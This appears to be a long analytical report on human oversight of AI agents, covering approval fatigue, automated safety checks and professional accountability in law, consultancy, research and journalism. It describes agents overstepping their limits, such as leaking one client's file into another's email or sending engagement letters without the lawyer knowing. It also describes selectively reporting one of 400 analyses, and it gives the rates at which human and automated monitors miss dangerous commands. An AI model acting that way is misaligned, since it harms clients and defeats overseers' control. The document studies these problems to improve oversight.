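People mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies require. Some policies forbid decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can satisfy by having someone click a button. Others rely on officials to override bad recommendations, but officials often misjudge which ones are bad. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite mistake and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Still other policies require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Explaining the algorithm to overseers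 does not reliably help, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the blame shifts from the leaders who chose it to the frontline worker who was supposed to catch the error, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

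Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than abandoning human oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it plans works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. A consultancy has no public to consult, but its partners could ask for the same evidence before an agent goes live.

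### What the users of agents do differently

The best reply to Green is that overseeing an agent is often a different task from those in his evidence. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. Unlike a judge with a risk score, who has to guess whether a stranger will commit a crime, the consultancy's analyst can look up a source. She can also change the agent's plan or stop its work without having to predict anything better than a machine does.

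Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support to this reply. It analyses how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at that time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

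People also seem to exercise more judgement over some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but a 39% rejection rate is still hard to reconcile with the view that people approve whatever an agent proposes.

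However, not every interruption catches an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

The same research covers nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in harder work, at 67% of calls for highly complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

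These figures show that Green's evidence doesn't settle whether human overseers catch agents' errors. But they cannot show that overseers do catch them, because nobody knew how many errors there were.

### Experiments with known errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes defective code that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Every participant encountered all three. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity, and how confident they felt.

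Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others had such evidence but misread it. In a policy report, reading for tone and logic would be a generic check, while searching a library catalogue for a cited article would be a diagnostic one, because the result depends on whether the article exists.

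The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". The consultancy's analyst would not have been alerted in this way unless she had looked up the source.

A better display does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they had to read a long list of the agent's steps. With a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that judged the new interface by whether its reviewers liked it would therefore be misled about their accuracy.

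#### One dangerous command in each session

In the largest experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an artificial test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic then tested its "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones, on the same commands.

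The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic's figures also imply how often the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, so adding a tired human reviewer after that check would have added almost no protection in this test. A reviewer who saw only a few difficult cases might have done better, but the experiment did not include that condition.

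The testers also caught fewer of the commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been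 doing different work from those who chose auto mode.

The percentages would not apply to the consultancy's email either. The consultancy's approver has a harder task, because a tester could recognise a destructive command from its text alone, while she would have to look up a source or know another client's file to check a report. However, she may also see far fewer requests.

### When agents write faster than people can read

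Experiments last an hour or two, but a software company that set out to double its output provides the best long-term record of how agents affect reviewers. Its programmers submit each change to the shared code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests each wrote rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which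 removes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is 1.46 times as many.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled, and review changed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
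| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading, but reviewers are unlikely to have had time to read twice as much.

#### What the flat quality figures show

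The company's merge rate and its share of reverts (pull requests that reverse an earlier change) stayed almost flat. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, though a manager could conclude from the same figures that the lost review had been unnecessary.

The merge rate is weak evidence because it measures how much gets through review, and review had become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, since someone should eventually have to undo bad code that got through. But a revert happens only after somebody notices the defect. The revert rate therefore omits faults that nobody has found yet, faults that a developer repairs without reversing the change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. It also doesn't show growth in the number of reverts. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, and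 the revert rate looks flat or better only because pull requests rose faster.

The equivalent for the consultancy would be the number of reports clients send back. If that number stayed flat while the firm doubled its output and halved its checking, the reports might be as sound as before, or the clients might not have checked the references.

#### Other projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. The share of pull requests that people reviewed stayed at about 80% for those made without AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those made with AI. The depth of review changed more. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI. This second decline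 suggests that large amounts of machine-written material also take reviewers' attention away from their colleagues' work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from people with no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that fewer of agents' pull requests went unreviewed over time in the projects it followed. The share fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This looks like a deliberate choice to focus review where mistakes matter more.

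These studies cover different projects and count reviews differently, so they do not directly contradict one another. An organisation can bring back human reviewers for nearly every change, as the last study found, and still get less from each review, as the comment counts suggest.

### Can an organisation measure its overseers?

An organisation cannot tell from a count of approvals alone whether its reviewers are catching errors. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and suggests two indicators. A low override rate, meaning that people rarely reject or modify an agent's actions, may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A short response time, meaning that they decide quickly, may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

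In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says that people who approve 99% of an AI's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. Janet Bastiman of Napier AI calls an override rate near zero "a red flag, not a success metric".

#### Testing the override rate

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and the reviewer makes no mistakes. On average she will approve 99% of the actions, so Hvizdalova's test would count her as a probable rubber stamp. If she reviews the actions in batches of 200, she will have nothing to reject in about 13% of batches (0.99^200).

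If 5% of the actions were wrong, the chance of a batch with no errors would be less than one in 25,000, so a reviewer who rejected nothing would almost certainly have missed some. A low override rate is therefore informative only if the organisation already knows roughly how often the agent errs, and it usually relies on the reviewer to find that out.

A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of good oversight. A reviewer who wanted to look diligent could reject ten of the 200 actions at random. If two of the 200 were wrong, she would have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one, and she would delay at least eight good ones. Green's judges overrode often and badly, yet they would have scored well on this measure.

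Response time is more useful at the extremes. A reviewer who approves a report with 60 references after 40 seconds has not checked the references. Less extreme times are hard to interpret. Ten minutes may include a phone call, and a shorter time may only reflect a clearer screen, as in the interface study where people worked faster with no meaningful change in accuracy. The record can also depend on what counts as a decision. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of a web agent and signalled approval by letting the video keep playing. A participant who had stopped watching would therefore produce the same record as one who agreed.

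#### Planting errors

The consultancy could test this more directly by putting known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It could take 20 old drafts, add an invented source to some and a passage from a fictitious client's file to others, and mix them with real work over two months. The mail system would have to block these drafts even if the reviewer approved them.

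If she caught 8 of the 20, the best estimate of her catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61% because the sample is small. That can still support a decision. On the invented costs used earlier for checking emails, review paid for itself if it caught more than about 17% of errors, and the whole interval is above that. If she caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 31% to 50%.

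The catch rate also helps the firm interpret the override rate, which on its own gives almost no indication of how many errors reached clients. Suppose the reviewer rejected four of 1,000 real emails, each for a genuine error. If she catches 40% of errors, there were probably about 10 in total, and six reached clients. At the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the total would be about 7 or 18.

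Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every invented source may still miss a leaked passage, so the firm should report results for the two separately. People may also read more carefully when they know that a test is possible, which is good for clients but inflates the result. The firm should tell its staff that it plants errors, though not when, and should use the results to change the work before it judges anyone. If all five reviewers miss the same kind of error, the fault is probably in what the firm asks them to do.

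Such a test would also provide the evidence Green demands. If the consultancy ran it before connecting the agent to the mail system, the partners would know whether their safeguard worked before relying on it.

### Four ways to spend attention

An organisation can have a person approve every action an agent takes or only the serious ones, check a sample afterwards, or use software to monitor for problems, but each method misses different errors.

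| Arrangement | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Nothing happens without someone's consent | Errors in a long queue of routine requests, as the reviewer tires |
| A person approves only grave actions | Reviewers have time for each decision | Actions that nobody classed as grave, and harm that builds up from small steps |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | It shows how often the agent errs, at low cost | Most individual errors, and the chance to stop any of them |
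| Software monitors every action | It does not tire, and can block an action at once | Errors that need expertise or outside knowledge to recognise |

Requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes may be less safe than requiring approval for only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each request using some of it up. On that assumption, safety is greatest when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them seriously wrong. A reviewer who sees all 200 might be so tired that she catches only one error. If software sends her only the 20 riskiest actions, and these include three of the four errors, she might catch two. The result depends on how well the software picks the 20, since a random selection would include fewer than one of the four errors on average.

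IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its scope of work, as well as for high-stakes and irreversible actions. This requirement could have caught the consultancy's agent when it opened the second client's file, if anyone had defined the agent's scope.

Sampling works for the file notes, where a mistake does little harm and a colleague can correct it later. It is a poor defence against rare disasters. If the firm checked 5% of its emails after sending them, it would have a 95% chance of missing any particular leak, and it would find any others too late to prevent them.

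Software is getting better at the fourth job. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the consultancy, software could block an email that quotes another client's files but could not reliably judge whether the sources support the conclusion.

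IMDA also recommends that an agent's action fail by default when the approval system fails. For example, if the only person who can approve an email is offline, the agent would hold it until that person could respond.

#### Tencent's approval defaults

Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy combines several of these arrangements, according to the case study in IMDA's framework. It can read files freely but needs new approval each session to edit them. Network requests also need approval, as do shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Once given, approval for shell commands is permanent for the project or command. CodeBuddy also asks users whether they trust an outside server that provides tools the first time they connect to it.

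Two features help the user judge a request. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. For example, it describes one long line of code as a full backup of the database that will not change the original. Software also checks for suspicious commands and requires new approval for them, even if the user has approved similar commands before. Without this check, one careless click on a permanent approval could let later suspicious commands run without review.

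Users and organisations can loosen the defaults for low-risk projects to reduce alert fatigue. Experience with Claude Code suggests that many users may switch off nearly all approvals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command. An organisation should therefore decide which approvals its staff can switch off. CodeBuddy's design is sensible, but IMDA's account of it gives no figures on how many bad actions users catch, so it isn't evidence that the design works.

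The consultancy could similarly approve the agent's access to each new website once. It should never give standing approval for emails to clients, because checking one email doesn't reveal whether the next contains a secret.

### What an organisation owes its overseers

If an organisation makes someone responsible for catching an agent's errors, it has to give them the means to do so. The EU AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems have competence, training, authority and support, but a consultancy has reason to ensure this whether or not the law applies.

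Time is the easiest requirement to calculate, but it is easily forgotten. If a report's references take five hours to check, one reviewer can properly check about one report a day. If the agent drafts four a day, the firm needs four reviewers, a faster way to check, or fewer reports. It should choose among these before setting an output target, which the software company studied by He and colleagues did not do. The researchers recommend that organisations set targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their production targets, and decide in advance what may go out without a person reading it.

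The choice of agent also affects how much work human reviewers have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation, READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that one system needed about a third more review.

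The reviewer also needs to know the subject well enough to doubt a plausible answer. IMDA gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but lack the engineering skill to judge whether the code is robust. Training should also cover the agent's typical failures. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, teaches users that its agents can misread unconventional careers and give less certain assessments of candidates with little data. The consultancy could show its reviewers real examples of invented citations and have them look up each source. General warnings to be vigilant are a poor substitute because automation bias persists despite training and instructions to verify.

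An overseer with authority can reject an agent's work without a fight. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware tells ITPro that people who face a long queue with little explanation will "just click through" and then absorb the blame. If the practice lead complains whenever a report is late, her analyst will learn to approve reports on time rather than hold them back. The analyst should be able to hold an email for an hour to look something up without the delay counting against her. When the queue grows too long for her to read, she should be able to tell the practice lead, who should then slow the agent down.

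## What do professional duties add in law firms, consultancies, research and newsrooms?

Professional duties require a named person or firm to vouch for the work, whatever tools helped produce it. A lawyer who signs a court filing, a researcher who puts her name on a paper and a reporter with a byline cannot answer a complaint by blaming the software. Before AI, the professions already applied this rule to work by trainees, research assistants and freelancers.

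A professional who signs a piece of work invites other people to rely on it without checking it themselves, and becomes the person who must answer for it if it is wrong. The signer can delegate the searching and drafting but not this responsibility, which is one reason why, in Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, accountability often does not transfer to a supplier along with the work. The professions differ in what they expect of the signer's institution and in who can punish a failure.

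| Field | Who vouches | What the institution owes | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The lawyer who signs or files | Policies, training and supervision | Courts, and the bodies that license lawyers |
| Consultancy | The firm whose name is on the report | Whatever the contract requires | Mainly the client |
| Research | Every listed author | An investigation if someone raises a concern | Journals, universities and funders |
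| News | The reporter and the publication | Editing, and prompt corrections | The employer, readers, and courts in libel cases |

### Law: the signer and the firm's leaders

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most US states have adapted, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, a firm's managers must set clear policies on how staff may use AI. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that the lawyers and other staff under them comply, which includes training them.

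How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest.

State bars have mostly followed the same approach. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that existing duties apply equally to solo lawyers and large firms, despite their different resources. According to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), the opinion covers agents as well as text tools.

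#### The Ayinde case

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Frederick Ayinde had applied to a London council as homeless, and a law centre (a charity that gives legal help) challenged the council in court for him. A solicitor ran the case with a paralegal's help, and they hired a barrister to write the legal argument, which relied on five cases that did not exist.

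When the council's lawyers questioned the cases, the barrister had the paralegal send a dismissive reply. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that the letter offered to correct the "citation errors" later and denied that the law centre owed any further explanation. The first judge to deal with the matter harshly criticised descriptions of the errors as minor or cosmetic. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* reports that he ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators, but could not find that AI was to blame. The barrister denied using AI, but her duty not to cite invented cases applied whether or not she had used it.

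Two senior judges then considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court, and treated the three people differently:

- The barrister's conduct reached the threshold for contempt. The judges did not start proceedings, partly because she was junior, there were questions about her supervision, and her regulator already had the case.
- The solicitor had not deliberately misled the court. It had not been the law centre's practice to check a barrister's authorities, and the judges accepted that it had little money and few staff. He still faced a referral to his regulator.
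- The paralegal was not at fault.

This outcome avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The paralegal sent the letter and the consultancy's analyst gave the agent its task, but neither had the standing to judge the underlying work.

The court also said more broadly that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports that this duty also covers lawyers who rely on research somebody else did with AI, and that the judges compared it with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. In *Al-Haroun*, the companion case, a solicitor had relied on research his own client did with AI tools.

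Such a duty is expensive to follow because a solicitor often cannot tell whether a barrister used AI. The only safe course is to look up every authority, which repeats work the client has already paid for. The law centre could least afford these checks, but looking up five cases would have taken less time than defending the letter.

The judges also said that managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which self-employed barristers share offices and staff) must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands and meets their duties when using AI. Issuing guidance is not enough, and in future hearings of this kind the court will ask whether leaders have taken such measures. Sanctions range from costs orders to striking out a case and referring a lawyer to a regulator, according to New Law Journal (2025).

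A managing partner therefore cannot rely on a policy that nobody follows. But the ruling leaves open which measures would be enough. A firm could record that someone other than the author opened each cited case, which would be easier to prove than that all staff had read the policy.

Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* includes the comment that the lawyers' conduct had more to do with their own practices and working cultures than with ChatGPT. This fits the letter, since no software made the team refuse to explain themselves. It fits the citations less well, because a tool that writes convincing citations makes it easier to file a false one by accident.

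### New rules for agents that file and send

These rulings and opinions mostly concern tools that give text to a lawyer, who then decides what to do with it. Several US state bars have since addressed agents directly.

California's guidance is the most detailed. The state's Supreme Court asked the bar in August 2025 to consider agents, and the bar's trustees approved the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in May 2026. Lawyers must not let an agent:

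- file documents, communicate with a court or make representations for them autonomously;
- send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review;
- decide substantive legal questions or communicate legal advice without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer.

A lawyer must oversee an agent more closely the more autonomy it has. She must understand when it can act without prompting and what data it can reach, and reassess it periodically because updates can change it. The guidance also warns that a badly configured agent with access to a firm's email and files may disclose one client's information in another client's matter. This happened at the invented consultancy. If the consultancy had been a Californian law firm, sending the email without review would have breached the guidance even if the report had contained no errors.

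Junior lawyers have their own duty not to use an agent in a way that breaks their professional obligations, even when a supervisor tells them to. The analyst at the consultancy had no professional rule to cite if the practice lead told her to let the agent send its own emails. Such a rule protects clients only if juniors can refuse without damaging their careers.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who sets an agent the goal of turning a website visitor into a client. To achieve this, the agent might send the visitor an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the lawyer could owe duties of competence, diligence and communication to someone she has never heard of and would not have agreed to represent. Even if the visitor does not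 become a client, what they told the chatbot might prevent the lawyer from acting for the other side.

The Oregon bar advises that a responsible lawyer should receive an automatic notice of any exchange that might make someone a client. Trained staff can review the exchanges. The bar also considers it prudent for a lawyer to approve an agent's autonomous actions, but does not firmly require it.

Florida may set stricter limits. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports a proposed opinion that agents should never take depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. The first two bans are easy to follow, but the third is much less clear, because choosing which of 4,000 documents matter to a case also takes judgement, and lawyers have used software to help with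 that for years.

A flat ban is simpler to enforce than California's requirement of "meaningful" review, because nobody has to decide how carefully a lawyer reviewed the agent's work. But it would rule out uses that a careful lawyer could supervise. If an agent proposed settlement figures and a lawyer approved each one, Florida's bar would have to decide whether the agent was negotiating.

The bars also disagree about what a lawyer is supervising. US rules require lawyers to supervise assistants who are not lawyers, and an agent resembles such an assistant. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the Oregon bar applies this rule to the agent's supplier, not to the agent itself. The lawyer must therefore check the supplier's security and competence. A firm that built its own agent would have no supplier to supervise. The Californian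 guidance avoids this problem by basing the duty to supervise an agent on the lawyer's own duty of competence.

None of this guidance has the force of a disciplinary rule. California has proposed changing the official comments on its rules (discussed below). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, treat verification as part of the lawyer's existing duty of diligence.

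### Consultancy: Deloitte Australia's report

Management consultants usually don't need a licence, so clients have to rely on the contract and the firm's reputation to enforce the standards that a regulator enforces for lawyers. Deloitte Australia's experience in 2025 is a test of how well these work.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and attributed words to a judge who had never written them. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte would repay the last instalment of its fee.

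The corrected version removed the false references and the quotation. It also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used an OpenAI-based tool, which the department had licensed and hosted. Deloitte did not say publicly that this tool had caused the errors. As the tool's supplier, the department could have asked how Deloitte was using it, but supplying it did not make the department the report's author.

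Deloitte answered to the department under the contract, and the department answered to its minister, Parliament and the public. Yet an outside academic who knew the field found the errors, despite having no part in either relationship.

The department replaced the report and recovered part of the fee. The recommendations stayed the same because the department and Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect the substance. Rudge said the recommendations could not be trusted when their foundations were faulty. His objection is reasonable for the invented quotation, because people reading a review of automated penalties would give a judge's words particular weight. But a false footnote does not prove that a recommendation is wrong. To find out, someone would have to trace which findings depended on which sources.

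A partial refund also does little to change how the firm produces its next report. To change that, a client could require consultants to disclose their use of AI before work begins, and a named partner to confirm that somebody has opened every source. The invented consultancy's clients could ask for the same terms, plus a promise that no agent will send them anything a person has not read.

### Research: why an AI cannot be an author

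Journals give the clearest reason for refusing to let a tool share responsibility. Under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many journals outside medicine also follow, an author must meet four conditions:

1. make a substantial contribution to the work;
2. draft it or revise it critically;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

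An agent can draft text and might contribute much to the analysis, but it fails the last condition because it cannot answer a journal's questions or suffer any consequence. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, took the same position in 2023, adding that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The human authors must disclose how they used the tool and are fully responsible for the parts it produced.

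The rule is not about how good the tool is. The organisers of Agents4Science, an experimental conference held in October 2025, chose differently and asked for AI systems as first authors. That may be a fair way to credit the work, but readers still need to know whom to contact about an error.

Human authors partly share accountability for a paper. Each must be able to say which colleague was responsible for which part, and must help resolve questions about the whole paper. A journal can correct or retract a paper but has no power to search a laboratory, so it normally refers suspected misconduct to the authors' university.

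These rules are harder to apply when agents run the research as well as write it up. Suppose an agent tries 400 ways of analysing a survey and reports only the one with the most striking result. The paper would mislead even if every number were correct and every source existed. A statement that the authors "used AI to improve the text" would not reveal the other 399 analyses. The authors can honestly accept accountability only if they have a record of all 400 and somebody has looked at it.

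### Newsrooms: Ars Technica's false quotations

In February 2026 the technology publication Ars Technica withdrew an article because it quoted a software developer as saying things he had never said. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on him. The false quotations came from an AI tool that a reporter had used, not from that agent.

The reporter said publicly that he had been ill and had tried to use AI to extract exact quotations from the developer's blog. When the first tool did not work, he turned to ChatGPT and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for the developer's words. He took full responsibility and said that his co-author had no part in the error.

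Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of Ars Technica, apologised to readers and to the developer for a serious failure of the publication's standards. Ars already had a written policy against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled as a demonstration. Futurism later reported that Ars no longer employed the reporter.

The publication accepted responsibility towards its readers, but one person bore the heaviest consequence. This is partly defensible, because he chose the tool, knew the policy, and could have checked the quotation against a public blog post in a minute. But an editor could have made the same check. The apology focused on the broken rule and gave readers little reason to think that editing would catch the next false quotation.

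Applying the High Court's approach to law firms to Ars would also mean asking whether editors compared quotations with their sources, even occasionally, and whether a sick reporter could hand over a story without a penalty. An organisation can forbid a practice without making it hard to do. Many newsrooms have no fact-checkers and rely on reporters to quote accurately. This worked tolerably when inventing a quotation usually required someone to lie, but a reporter using an AI tool can do it by mistake.

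### What changes when the agent acts first

In the Deloitte, Ars and *Ayinde* cases, people could have checked the finished text before anyone outside relied on it, but did not. These cases support two conclusions about agents fairly directly: a tool's error does not excuse the person who vouches for the work, and a written policy does not prove that an institution supervised anyone.

An agent with access to a court's filing system can submit a document before any lawyer has read it. The lawyer who gave it her login has in effect signed in advance whatever it files. She therefore has to use her professional judgement when deciding what the agent may file and whether it must wait for her approval, because she will have no later chance to refuse. Under the Californian ban on autonomous filing, a lawyer must approve a document before it is filed.

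The remedies from these cases also work less well for an agent's actions. Ars could withdraw an article and Deloitte could issue a corrected report, but if an agent has sent an engagement letter, the lawyer may have to withdraw properly from representing a client she never meant to take on.

Even when a person gives the final sign-off, an agent may have made important choices she did not see. The Californian guidance warns that agents can prioritise issues and sequence legal steps, and so shape a lawyer's strategy. Suppose an agent considers six arguments for an appeal and drafts a brief using three. The lawyer can verify every citation in the brief without learning that the agent dropped the strongest argument. To vouch for the strategy as well as the text, she needs to see the rejected arguments or choose the arguments herself before the agent starts writing.

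Most professional rules also barely address what the agent read. A signature covers only the finished text, so keeping clients' files apart still depends on the agent's permissions and logs.

### Does a signature mean anything at high volume?

A sceptic can object that these duties work only if people read what they sign, and that agents will make this impossible. A partner who signs 40 documents a week and spends 15 minutes on each needs ten hours. If agents triple the firm's output, she must spend 30 hours or cut each review to five minutes. Evidence on code reviewers suggests that she will do something closer to the second.

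A partner's signature still establishes who must answer for a report. A client with a defective report does not need to prove that the partner read it carelessly, or at all. The prospect of punishment also gives the partner a reason to slow down, but punishment has not stopped AI-invented material from reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about such material, and it has grown past a thousand cases despite well-publicised sanctions. Part of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from judges looking harder, so the database cannot show how many more cases there would have been without sanctions.

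The objection therefore holds for checking but not for responsibility. If a firm lets output grow beyond what its partners have time to check, the partner who signs can still be blamed, but her signature no longer provides the protection it was supposed to. Her position is then like that of the analyst in the crumple zone, though she is better paid and often has the power to refuse the extra work.

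The State Bar of California's first draft rule would have required lawyers to verify every AI output, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The bar's ethics committee revised the draft after public comments. The new version, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would require lawyers to exercise professional judgement over all aspects of using AI and to verify the accuracy and existence of every authority they cite. Consultation on this version closed on 6 August 2026.

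The narrower duty is probably better, because a lawyer can look up every case she cites and a court can tell whether she did. Nobody can verify everything an agent produces over several hundred steps, and people tend to treat a duty they cannot meet as a formality. But the separate guidance makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, so a California lawyer who uses an agent heavily has two standards to reconcile.

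Some research institutions have instead limited the volume of submissions. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had used AI to submit large numbers of them. The following month, the computer science section of arXiv, a server for papers that have not been through peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. Such limits are crude because they also hold back productive researchers who check everything, but they protect the time of the people who have to read the submissions.

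In the American Bar Association's contract example, a lawyer can replace some reading with a test of the tool. This suits large sets of similar documents whose errors someone can correct. It suits court filings badly, because a lawyer who relies on a tool that is right about 98 cases in 100 will eventually present a false one to a judge.

A firm can also make the signature more specific, because a client learns very little from "Approved". If the partner instead writes "I opened all 60 sources, and I did not check the budget figures", the client knows what she is vouching for and where to be careful. A partner who has not opened the sources would also find it much harder to sign, because she would have to write something she knows to be false.

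## How do open knowledge communities hold the operators of agents to account?

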